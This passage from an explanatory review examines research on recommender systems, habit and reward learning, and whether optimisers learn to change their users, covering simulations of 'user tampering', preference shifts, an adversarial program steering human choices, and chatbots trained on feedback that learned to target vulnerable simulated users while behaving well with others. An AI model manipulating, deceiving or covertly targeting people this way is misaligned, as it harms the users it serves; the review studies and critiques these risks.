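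Gambling shows that a behaviour can become addictive without a drug. Clark (2014), in *Disordered gambling*, describes how the American psychiatric manual DSM-5 moved gambling disorder into the same category as substance addictions after researchers documented many similarities. Problematic social media use may not belong in that category, because Gunschera et al. (2026) conclude that their findings challenge the idea that it resembles established addictions in the brain.

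### What likes teach people who post

The best-known evidence of reward learning on social media is about likes. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums, two about fashion and one about gardening. They wanted to know whether people space their posts the way a rat spaces its lever presses.

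According to the theory they used, posting in quick succession takes effort, while waiting means missing out on likes. In the simplest version, the cost of waiting a time t between posts is

cost = C/t + R × t

Here C measures the effort and R is the average rate of reward. The optimal wait is t = √(C/R), so the theory predicts that more likes lead to shorter waits. If the reward rate quadruples, the wait halves.

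The Instagram data matched the direction of this prediction. Waits were about 18%, or roughly eight hours, shorter when people's estimated reward rate was high rather than low. On the forums, the difference was 8% to 18%. For about 70% of the Instagram users, a model with reward learning explained the timing better than one without it.

To test whether likes affect how soon people post again, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes on an imitation social network for 25 minutes. Each post received 0 to 9 likes in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited 10.9% longer between posts when they got fewer likes.

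This is good evidence that a higher rate of social reward makes people post faster. The experiment did not test the effect of unpredictability, because the number of likes varied over a range of the same width in both halves. It also measured posting, which most people do far less often than scrolling. A recommender influences likes indirectly, by deciding how many people see a post, but the experiment had no recommender.

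### Habits and their cues

A habit, unlike reward learning, becomes less sensitive to rewards as it strengthens. *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior* (Anderson and Wood, 2023) lists some of the cues that can set off social media use: a place such as the couch, a time of day, a mood such as boredom, the phone itself, an app's icon, a notification or the layout of the screen.

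To test whether habit blunts the effect of rewards, Anderson and Wood tracked 121 Facebook users for a week. They recorded 1,907 posts, and research assistants checked for new reactions about every 15 minutes between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. Participants also rated how much they posted "automatically" or "without thinking". People with weak habits posted again sooner when their last post had attracted more likes and hearts. For people with strong habits, the number of reactions made no detectable difference.

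The habitual posters said that feedback mattered to them at least as much as it did to others, and they expected it to make them post more. They were apparently unaware of how little it affected them.

A change in Facebook's design in 2007 provided a further test. The company made people's posts more prominent, which encouraged occasional users to post more but not frequent users, whose posting was disrupted by the new features. Anderson and Wood (2021) had reported a similar result for a design change in 2008, which hindered only frequent, habitual users. The old layout was probably one of the cues for the habit, since changing it could interrupt their posting.

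In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) estimated how much reward and habit each contribute to individual people's posting. They fitted seven models to the timing of posts by 2,696 Twitter users. The best models combined a reward part, which speeds up posting after more likes, with a habit part, which repeats the person's recent pace. Habit had more weight for more frequent posters, but the relationship was weak and explained only about 1% of the differences between people. Frequent posters also did not learn more slowly from likes overall, which fits poorly with the idea that they ignore likes. In one version of the model, they reacted less only when a post did worse than expected.

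Younger people and women relied slightly more on rewards, and older people and men slightly more on habit. Turner and colleagues found no link between wellbeing and habit strength, which is a reason not to treat a strong habit as a sign of harm.

The dissertation *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use* reports an experiment in which 320 people scrolled through prepared sets of tweets. Less habitual scrollers were more likely to linger on a tweet that was especially interesting compared with what they were used to. Habitual scrollers' behaviour depended relatively little on how interesting the tweets were.

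If the most habitual users scroll in much the same way whatever the feed contains, the recommender has less influence over them from one post to the next than over occasional users. A finely tuned sequence may therefore do less to hold them. The recommender may matter more at the start, when good posts encourage someone to open the app often enough for a habit to form. After that, cues could bring the person back even if the posts got worse.

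Many of the cues have nothing to do with which posts people see. In *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) set up accounts as teenagers on 17 large platforms and found 583 examples of designs that encourage longer use. They sorted these into four strategies: pressuring people, enticing them, lulling them into carrying on without thinking, and putting obstacles in the way of leaving. Social media services used twice as many as the other platforms. Many things other than the choice of posts could therefore explain a long session or a quick return, although the study didn't measure how much any design adds to people's use.

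### Brain scans of personalised videos

*A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies* describes a 2021 study that scanned the brains of 30 TikTok users while they watched new clips. Some clips came from the recommendations in their own accounts and others from the general recommendations for new users. The personalised clips produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, a set of brain areas that researchers often link to thoughts about oneself. These areas also worked more closely with areas that process sight and sound during the personalised clips.

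A second experiment, in *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior*, compared clips that TikTok chose using its model of each participant with clips that the researchers picked at random. The personalised clips activated two brain areas that the researchers had linked to self-motivated behaviour in animals, though the random clips also activated some similar areas.

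These results suggest that personalisation changes how people process videos. They don't show that anyone found it harder to stop, and both experiments compared groups of clips rather than different orders of the same clips. People's brains presumably also respond differently to a favourite song than to a random one. In May 2026, *Association between usage intensity of short video platforms and altered brain function* still described the neural basis of the effects of heavy short-video use as unclear.

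### A simulated user and a learning recommender

The studies of habit leave out the recommender, and the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model don't learn. In *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) simulated a user and a recommender that learn from each other's behaviour.

The simulated user has two ways of valuing an action. One works like a habit and relies on the rewards that the action has brought in the past. The other plans ahead, using the user's knowledge of what tends to follow. A parameter β sets the balance between them:

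value = β × (value from planning) + (1 − β) × (value from habit)

Suppose that another session has a value of −2 under planning, because of the tiredness that follows, and +3 under habit. If β is 0.8, the combined value is −1 and the user does something else. If β is 0.5, the combined value is +0.5 and the user opens the app.

The recommender is a bandit algorithm that gives more weight to recent reactions, so it can adapt as what the user accepts changes. In the most detailed version, it chooses among four kinds of content. Short use brings moderate rewards and few penalties, while prolonged use risks a bad state that Bolis and colleagues call "aftereffects". They ran 900 simulations for each combination of settings.

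Users who relied more on planning were more likely to find the best way to behave, and those who did more planning at each step found it sooner. The recommender reliably learned which of the four options its users found most rewarding, and Bolis and colleagues conclude that it could steer them towards overuse. Many more users got into trouble when the researchers hid the healthy state from them, so they could not learn what they would gain by stopping. These included users who gave planning and habit equal weight. In the simulation, then, planning protected users only if they had an accurate picture of life without the app.

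Bolis and colleagues call a simulated user "addicted" if the user doesn't follow the best possible policy, a definition broad enough that it would include many people who watch slightly too much television. They also built the harm of prolonged use into the simulated world, and they report no comparison with a recommender that doesn't learn, so the results can't show how much of the overuse came from the recommender's learning. The recommender had only four kinds of content to choose from, which gave it far less opportunity to find an effective combination than a real feed has.

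## Whether the optimiser learns to change its users

A recommender can keep people watching by learning what they already respond to. In theory, it could also change what they respond to, so that later posts hold their attention more easily. A company might not notice the difference, because engagement and retention would rise either way.

The argument that training leads to the second outcome has three premises and a conclusion:

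1. The training objective counts what users will do later, such as coming back tomorrow.
2. What the feed shows now alters that later behaviour.
3. The training method can credit the later gain to the earlier choice.
4. Training therefore favours choices that make users easier to hold.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) links the concern to the computer scientist Stuart Russell and calls the behaviour "user tampering".

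Suppose a choice costs c units of engagement now and adds g units to every later visit. With a discount of γ per visit, the choice pays if

c < g(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = gγ/(1 − γ)

If γ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, so a system that optimises only the immediate reward never accepts an immediate loss for a later gain. With a discount of 0.95 per visit, as in Kuaishou's RLUR, the right-hand side is 19g. If the gaps between visits are measured in raw hours, such a system would accept a delay of up to 19 hours before the next visit if every later gap then became an hour shorter.

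The first premise holds for systems like RLUR but not for a ranker that trains only on immediate reactions. The second is true in a weak sense, since almost anything people watch can affect what they do next. But the argument is most worrying if the feed causes a preference shift, a change in what people want. A preference shift is hard to distinguish from discovery, where someone sees climbing videos for the first time and finds that they like them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds the possibility that a narrow range of experience can leave people with mistaken beliefs about their own tastes.

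Even if all three premises hold, improving predictions may be an easier way to keep users engaged than changing the users. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore call tampering "learnable" if a system could gain reward by influencing people's opinions. A system "exploits" it only if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Nobody can train a system on real people under that condition, so in practice researchers can check for exploitation only in simulation.

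### Why a short-sighted system isn't automatically safe

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes that a learning system causes in its own future data (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*). A model that predicts which news stories people will click can become more accurate by getting better at prediction, but also by changing individual users' interests so that they are easier to predict, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

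A short-sighted model gets no credit for changes whose benefits come later. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to make such changes "hidden" in this case, meaning that it exists but training doesn't lead the model to act on it. They built small tests to check when an incentive stays hidden.

In one test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect in a game against its own previous choice. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. Constant cooperation earns 0 points a round and constant defection earns −0.5, but a program that maximises only its score in the current round should defect. Simple programs of this kind almost always defected.

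The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but those that happened to cooperate tended to score better, so the training kept and duplicated them.

Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, uses no population of copies but also failed in three of five runs. It cooperated 80% to 90% of the time even though its settings gave future rewards no weight. When a program mostly repeats its last action, its cooperation usually follows cooperation and earns 0, while its defection usually follows defection and earns −0.5. Cooperating can then appear to earn more in the current round, although the benefit comes from having cooperated in the round before.

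A short-sighted ranker retrained on its own log could make a similar mistake. Suppose it shows gossip mainly to people who have become used to gossip over several months. The log will contain good reactions to gossip, and the model will rank gossip higher, although it gives no weight to the future.

Companies also select among versions of their rankers in a way that resembles population-based training. Instagram tunes its score weights in live tests, and engineers elsewhere keep versions that raise time spent or active days over a week or more. An A/B test normally keeps each user on the same version throughout, so any change a version causes in its users affects the test result. Repeated tests could therefore favour settings that make people easier to keep engaged, even if the ranker optimises only for the next post. This is an inference from a toy problem, and it is conjecture that it has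 happened in a deployed feed.

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news recommender. Showing a story at the top to one type of user always increased that type's interest in the topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top story interested them. The researchers acknowledge that users drifted under every training method, and tested whether the method made a difference. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training and changed users' interests more. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more drift only once accuracy passed about 60%, which suggests that weak models couldn't exploit their effect on users.

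### Simulated users who can be changed

The best-known demonstrations of tampering use reinforcement learning that counts future rewards. In Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets one point per click. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others.

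The simulation has one rule about influence. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking left-wing articles rises by a random factor, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research suggesting that opposing political content can polarise people.

The recommender used Q-learning and had to infer the rule from clicks. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their views, mostly showed right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse for right-wing users and used similar strategies on users it hadn't been trained on.

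Suppose each right-wing article shown multiplies the user's chance of clicking later left-wing articles by 1.1. Showing the first one loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the user has a 10% chance of clicking it instead of 40%. But it also raises the chance for every later left-wing article from 40% to 44%, so eight of those articles more than make up for the loss. Seven right-wing articles in a row bring the chance up to the 75% limit. A 30-article session then yields 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 expected clicks, compared with 12 from showing left-wing articles throughout.

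The benefit of polarising people follows directly from the rule. Without the rule, a right-wing article would only help the recommender infer the user's views. The recommender didn't try to polarise the centrist user, to whom the rule doesn't apply. The simulation still shows that an ordinary algorithm can find such a rule, identify the users it applies to and time recommendations to exploit it.

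The simulated users also cannot leave before seeing all 30 recommendations. On a real feed, seven unwelcome articles in a row might make many people close the app, and the early loss of engagement would then bring no later gain.

A simple alternative policy earned similar rewards in the simulation. It chose sources at random for the first ten recommendations, then recommended only the source with the most clicks per showing. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly settled on tampering instead. But ten random choices would include about three opposing articles, so the alternative also benefited from some polarisation.

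*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates a different kind of influence, in which users gradually adopt preferences they expect the feed to satisfy, while giving some weight to what they want now. Preferences are represented as directions on a circle. All users started near 130°, but they chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, which made them easier to engage.

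The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, one trained with reinforcement learning, and a third trained with a penalty for changing users. They measured total engagement with the chosen items using three sets of preferences: those users ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | By preferences under this recommender | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
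|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning produced the most engagement, but users got nothing from what they chose when judged by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted their preferences in the same direction, but less. Avoiding reinforcement learning would therefore reduce the shift in this simulation but not prevent it.

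Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users, and that real settings may differ. In their set-up, users with certain preferences are easiest to engage, so the system is rewarded for shifting users towards those preferences, and it can do so because users tend to adopt convenient preferences. In 2022, they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

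Deciding which shifts are undesirable is also hard, because people may be happy with their new tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can influence what people want. Each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### Steering people with rewards

The closest experiment on real people comes from psychology. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate people, using records of their behaviour in simple tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer the imitation towards a chosen goal. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

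In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face if their choice earned a reward. The adversary's goal was to make people prefer one square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square but could decide when. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

The adversary began by repeatedly rewarding choices of the target square, then did so less often once the person had settled on it. It assigned the other square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose that square, so the person never saw most of them. If the person switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often.

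The adversary's success depended on an accurate model of people. Against the model that imitated human players, the adversary trained on human data reached 76%, while one trained against a simple learning algorithm reached only 58%.

The second task is closer to ordering posts. People saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common shape but not for a rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it couldn't adapt to each person because it received no information about their responses. The 139 participants made an average of 11.7 errors, 23% more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random.

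The third was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut repayments sharply and paid nothing back in the last round. With a different goal, the same method reduced the gap between the two players' earnings.

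These results are good evidence that a program can learn from records of behaviour how to influence people through timing and order, but they don't show that it can change what people want. In the first task, people wanted rewards throughout, and the adversary misled them about where to find rewards.

A feed also has much less control over its users than the adversary had over its participants. In the first and third tasks, the adversary controlled exactly when people earned money, whereas a recommender has to predict which posts will feel rewarding. The participants could choose from only a few actions, none of which was to leave and do something else. The adversary also had a specific goal in each task, while a feed optimised for return visits gets a noisy signal hours or days later. But a large service has far more data about its users and can keep learning from them for years.

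### When feedback loops run away

A feedback loop can arise without an optimiser that learns to change people. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, simulated a user whose interest in an item rises slightly with each click and falls slightly each time they ignore it. They defined a feedback loop as a change in interests that grows without limit. Interests grew under all four methods they tested, including one that chose items at random, though growth was much slower with that method. A loop in a simulation like this is therefore not evidence that the recommender has learned to influence anyone.

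Random noise in the user's interests didn't stop the loop. Occasional resets did, for example when someone finishes planning a holiday and loses interest in travel videos. If each step adds an average of d to someone's interest, and a complete reset happens with probability q, the average rise levels off at about

d × (1/q − 1)

In the simulation, the average step was at most 0.005. A 1% chance of a reset then limits the rise to about 0.5, on a scale where interests start between −1 and 1. A 10% chance limits it to 0.045. So the strength of the loop depends partly on how often events outside the app reset a user's interest. Khritankov and Pilkevich did not measure how often this happens to real users.

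*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) shows mathematically that a perfectly accurate model often drives users' interests to extremes quickly. The best remedies it found were to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new ones, with the pool growing at least in proportion to time. In the model from *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025), users who notice the recommender's influence and are able to consume less can prevent or limit unwanted changes in their opinions.

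Researchers have recently replaced such simple formulas with language models that simulate users. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used Amazon shopping data to create 5,000 simulated buyers of office products and 20,000 of toys and games. In each of 15 rounds, every buyer picked one item from a recommended list, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the new choices. Generative recommenders generally kept showing each buyer a wider range of products than older designs did, but repeated retraining could still narrow the range of items they generated.

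This experiment directly tests short-sighted systems that learn from their own data. It shows that retraining can narrow what people see even when the system gets no reward for changing them. The simulated buyers had to choose something every round, so the experiment can't show whether a narrower selection would keep real people using the system or bore them.

*SimUSER* (2025) tested whether exposure to recommendations changes simulated users' tastes. Its recommender offered 50 language-model users only action and horror films. The users came to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations, and tended to rate very different genres lower. But language models learn from human writing, which includes the idea that people come to like what is familiar. The simulated users may have reproduced that idea, in which case the result doesn't show how strongly it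 applies to people on a feed.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps offers much better evidence about real users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a spring 2022 campaign meant to reduce late-night viewing. The company recruited 28 celebrities to record short videos telling people to go to bed. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the app slightly raised these videos' ranking scores for users in the treatment group. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed.

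The researchers compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks afterwards. These are large effects for a boost that gave each user at most one extra reminder, so the experiment would be worth repeating.

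Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned about tastes that people already had. Before the campaign, it seldom showed celebrity videos to some users, so it had few reactions showing that they liked them. On this account, the reminders to go to bed produced those reactions, and the recommender learned to keep these users up by showing them more related videos.

The experiment supports the weak form of the second premise, because briefly changing what people saw affected how long they used the app weeks later. It provides no evidence that a recommender would select such an exposure for its long-term effect, since the company introduced the boost by hand.

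The company randomised the boost but not the recommender's later learning, so the evidence that this learning caused the increase is less direct than the evidence for the increase itself. Some users may instead have acquired a taste for celebrity videos or a habit of watching late at night. The company could test for such changes by giving both groups the same unpersonalised feed for a while afterwards. If the treatment group still behaved differently, the users themselves would have changed, but the test would not show whether they had formed a habit, discovered an existing taste or changed their preferences.

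### Short horizons and few controls

Sceptics doubt that deployed systems can do what the simulated ones do. A commenter on an essay by Vendrov and Nixon on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that recommenders cause any major problem. One of the essay's authors accepted that the evidence for specific harms was weak, but maintained that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning can produce complex new sequences of actions and constantly encounter new situations. The commenter replied that most reinforcement learning seems better understood as repeating what worked in the past.

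An optimiser may learn to tamper with its users just by repeating what worked. The Q-learning program in the political simulation tried different recommendations many times and kept the ones that led to more clicks, without using any theory of polarisation.

Real systems optimise over different time horizons. OneRec's reward covers only single videos, so changing someone's tastes over a month earns no reward. RLUR counts later visits, but it controls only eight score weights. That limits how precisely it could steer anyone, but it doesn't rule out tampering, which occurred with only three options in the political recommender and six in Carroll and colleagues'.

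Noise is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of controls. The simulated users follow fixed rules and respond to little besides the recommendations, but real people often come back for reasons unrelated to the feed. A system would have to separate a small effect from those other influences to learn that videos shown in one week changed someone's tastes two weeks later.

The effect could still be large for a few people. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This result may not carry over to feeds, which usually have to choose from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write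 whatever suits the person. If a feed did have a large effect on so few people, an A/B test would show only a small average gain.

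## What experiments show about use, habits and wellbeing

Company A/B tests usually compare two versions of the same ranking system, so they provide little evidence about how the system as a whole affects people. Some researchers have tested bigger changes by replacing the ranking altogether, paying people to use their apps less, or having them leave an app for weeks. Several also asked people what they wanted, which company logs rarely record.

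### Replacing the ranking

The simplest alternative to a ranked feed shows the newest posts first. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this on consenting Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election campaign. For three months, some users had chronological feeds and the others kept the usual ranking. The chronological group spent substantially less time on both services. Cunningham reports falls of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram in three-month tests in 2020, and these figures appear to come from this experiment.

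According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, people with chronological feeds spent some of that time on other platforms. The chronological feed also showed them more political and untrustworthy content on both services, and less uncivil content on Facebook. None of this significantly changed their political attitudes, their knowledge or how polarised they were.

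A chronological feed is still personal, because it shows posts from accounts the user chose to follow. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, went further and replaced a personalised feed with random posts. The experiment ran from February to December 2023 on an Indian app similar to TikTok, which Kalra calls "TipTop" to hide its identity. The app has about 200 million users, most of whom follow few accounts or none. Two million users got the random feed, six million kept the usual one, and neither group knew about the experiment. Kalra analysed 231,814 Hindi-speaking users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

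In the first month, people with the random feed spent 35% less time on the app, a drop of about five minutes a day. They viewed 14% fewer posts, so they apparently also spent less time on each one. They logged in less often and were more likely to leave the app for good.

A before-and-after comparison without a control group would have been misleading. The average person in the sample viewed 1,087 posts in December, but control users viewed only about 250 in the first month of the experiment, although their ranking had not changed. Kalra had selected people who were active in December, and many people who are unusually active one month are less active later, whatever posts they see.

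The 35% fall is among the best evidence that personalised ranking keeps people on an app, but it doesn't show how. The personalised feed may have exploited people's impulses, or it may have been much better than a random one. Kalra leans towards the second explanation and argues that people value personalisation because it saves them from searching for what they like.

The experiment also gives evidence on whether a feed changes what people want. Kalra focused on "toxic" posts, many of which attacked India's Muslim minority. People with the random feed saw 27% fewer of these posts but shared only 20% fewer, because they became more likely to share the ones they did see. In telephone surveys after the experiment, their political attitudes didn't differ from the control group's, despite months of seeing different posts. The survey of over 8,000 people was large enough to rule out differences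 as small as five percentage points. This is evidence against large shifts in political preferences, but not against smaller ones or shifts in other tastes.

The heaviest viewers of toxic posts cut their use the most when given the random feed. They viewed 23% fewer posts overall and reported spending more time on other apps. The 20% of users who had seen the smallest share of toxic posts didn't cut their viewing, even though the random feed showed them more toxic posts than before. An average effect on use can therefore come mainly from people with strong or unusual tastes.

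Kalra also planned to measure users' wellbeing and how much they would pay for a personalised feed. The experiment's 2023 registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, lists both among the outcomes, but neither is among the paper's four main findings.

### Improving a ranking that already works

An experiment at Netflix suggests that improving a mature recommender adds much less viewing time than the third that an app can lose when personalisation is removed. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) followed 8.56 million subscribers for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood on the first day, while the other got every improvement that Netflix released during the test.

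Two months of improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21%. The effects held steady or grew over the 60 days. An earlier estimate from a statistical model suggested that going back to matrix factorisation, the method from the Netflix Prize era, would cut viewing days by 4%. By that measure, two months of work achieved about a twentieth of the company's gain in viewing days since it relied on that method.

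The improvements also shifted recommendations from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, and viewing shifted with them. Netflix's engineers had adjusted the models, the data and the weights on actions such as playing or rating a title, but none of these changes targeted popularity. This is another measured case of an optimiser changing what people watch in a way that nobody specified.

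It is harder to tell whether people liked the new mix better. They watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour on the first day (or to the end, if the title was shorter) and gave 0.57% more positive ratings. But both figures fell slightly as a share of all the titles they started. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix during the project, point out that people tend to like each additional title less, so extra viewing would lower the average even if every recommendation had improved. The figures would also fit a recommender that had become better at getting people to start titles they didn't much want. A further analysis intended to separate these explanations was inconclusive about whether the newly chosen titles suited people better or worse.

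### What people say they want

Researchers can't settle that question with logs, but asking people can help. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking chose for each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, shuffled the two sets together and asked about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

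The table gives the difference between ranked and latest tweets in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Answer | Ranked tweets compared with the latest ones |
|---|---|
| The author is expressing anger | +0.47 |
| The tweet made me angry | +0.27 |
| The tweet made me happy | +0.12 |
| I want to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
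| I want to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal tests had already shown that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline. So for political tweets, a system that increased use was choosing tweets that people said they wanted less. Inconsistent preferences would produce this result in a deployed ranker, and it is some of the most direct public evidence of them.

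Across all tweets, though, people slightly preferred the ranked ones, which doesn't fit the idea that the ranking mostly served impulses they would disown. Milli and colleagues also took a snapshot of each timeline and didn't change anyone's use, so the unwanted political tweets may not have been the ones that kept people on Twitter for longer. And not wanting to see a tweet is a much less serious problem than trying to stop scrolling and failing.

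*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's values with their feeds on the same service, by then called X. In autumn 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition or protecting nature. A language model then judged which values each post in their feeds expressed. For each person, the researchers calculated the correlation between two rankings of the values, one by how much the person cared about them and one by how often they appeared in posts. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

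People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm tended to promote from among those posts. People had chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, and the ranking then tended to favour values they held less strongly. The correlation with the promoted values was more negative for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

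Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with, and X's published formula from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. An argumentative reply would then bring the user more posts to argue with. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested this, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people. X has since cut the weight of a reply to about ten times that of a like. If the explanation is right, the mismatch should have shrunk too, which a repeat of the study could check.

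### An audit with simulated viewers

Researchers can also test a recommender with accounts they control. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, created 560 automated accounts. Each started from a video about news, fitness or gaming, or from a random one, and then picked 100 more videos from the "Up Next" list. Some accounts always chose the video whose transcript had the most words expressing anger. Others looked for grievance, negative or positive language, or talk of "us" and "them". A control group chose at random, and another group preferred transcripts that used the letter h often, to test how YouTube would respond to an arbitrary preference.

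Accounts that chose angry videos got recommendations with 138% more angry language than control accounts did when they started from news, and 271% more when they started from fitness. Accounts that preferred the letter h got 20% to 32% more of it, so a small part of the increase in angry language might come from following any consistent rule when choosing videos.

The audit suggests that most of the anger in the recommendations came from the video on the screen and what other people had watched after it, rather than from YouTube learning that these viewers liked anger. When Habib and Nithyanand requested recommendations for the same videos without signing in, so that YouTube had no viewing history to use, the lists contained even more angry language. The viewing history reduced the anger by 6% to 9%. When the researchers checked what the accounts were shown next to a fixed set of unrelated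 videos, anger was 14% higher for news but not reliably higher for gaming or random videos.

This fits the earlier account of how a system discovers combinations from many users' behaviour. But the accounts were automated and programmed to choose the angriest video every time, which few people do, and they couldn't get bored or leave. The paper still contains unfilled placeholders, such as "YY%" for the share of videos with transcripts, so its exact figures deserve some caution.

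### Changing only what comes next

One small experiment came much closer to testing a sequence on real people. In *WATCHLENS*, Kim and Lee (2026) built an open platform for video experiments and tried it on 30 university students over four days. The home feed always drew evenly on five categories from a pool of 1,000 popular short videos. Kim and Lee varied only the suggestions shown beside a video once it was opened. For two days the suggestions came from the same category as the current video, and for two days they came from all five. Half of the students had the two versions in the opposite order, so that fatigue wouldn't favour either one.

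| Median per student | Mixed suggestions | Similar suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time per session | 700 seconds | 1,079 seconds |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |
| Viewing time per video | 34 seconds | 45 seconds |

Sessions were 54% longer with similar suggestions. The satiation model predicted the opposite for cooking and football clips, where alternating between the two kept people watching. Both can be right, because students who tired of a category could go back to the mixed feed, and the 200 or so videos in one category can still vary a lot. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more varied sequence keeps people watching longer.

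Most of the extra time came from watching each video for longer, not from watching more videos. When students left a video, they closed the site 2.5% of the time with similar suggestions and 3.0% of the time with mixed ones, a difference Kim and Lee treat as negligible. Similar suggestions mainly kept students from returning to the home feed.

Students also had to use the platform for at least 20 minutes a day, which they could do in one long session or several short ones, so longer sessions don't necessarily mean more use overall. They had to click on each next video instead of swiping, and Kim and Lee don't report whether any students stayed longer than they intended.

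### Separating habit from a lack of self-control

The experiments so far changed the feed and measured what people did. Economists have instead changed how much people use their apps. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to separate two reasons why people might use social media more than they would like. One is habit formation, where using an app today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The other is a self-control problem, where a person plans to stop at ten o'clock but then prefers to carry on when the time comes.

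To detect habit formation, researchers paid people to use their apps less for a while and then stopped paying. If today's use had no effect on tomorrow's, use would return to normal as soon as the payments stopped. Any reduction that remained must have come from the period of lower use.

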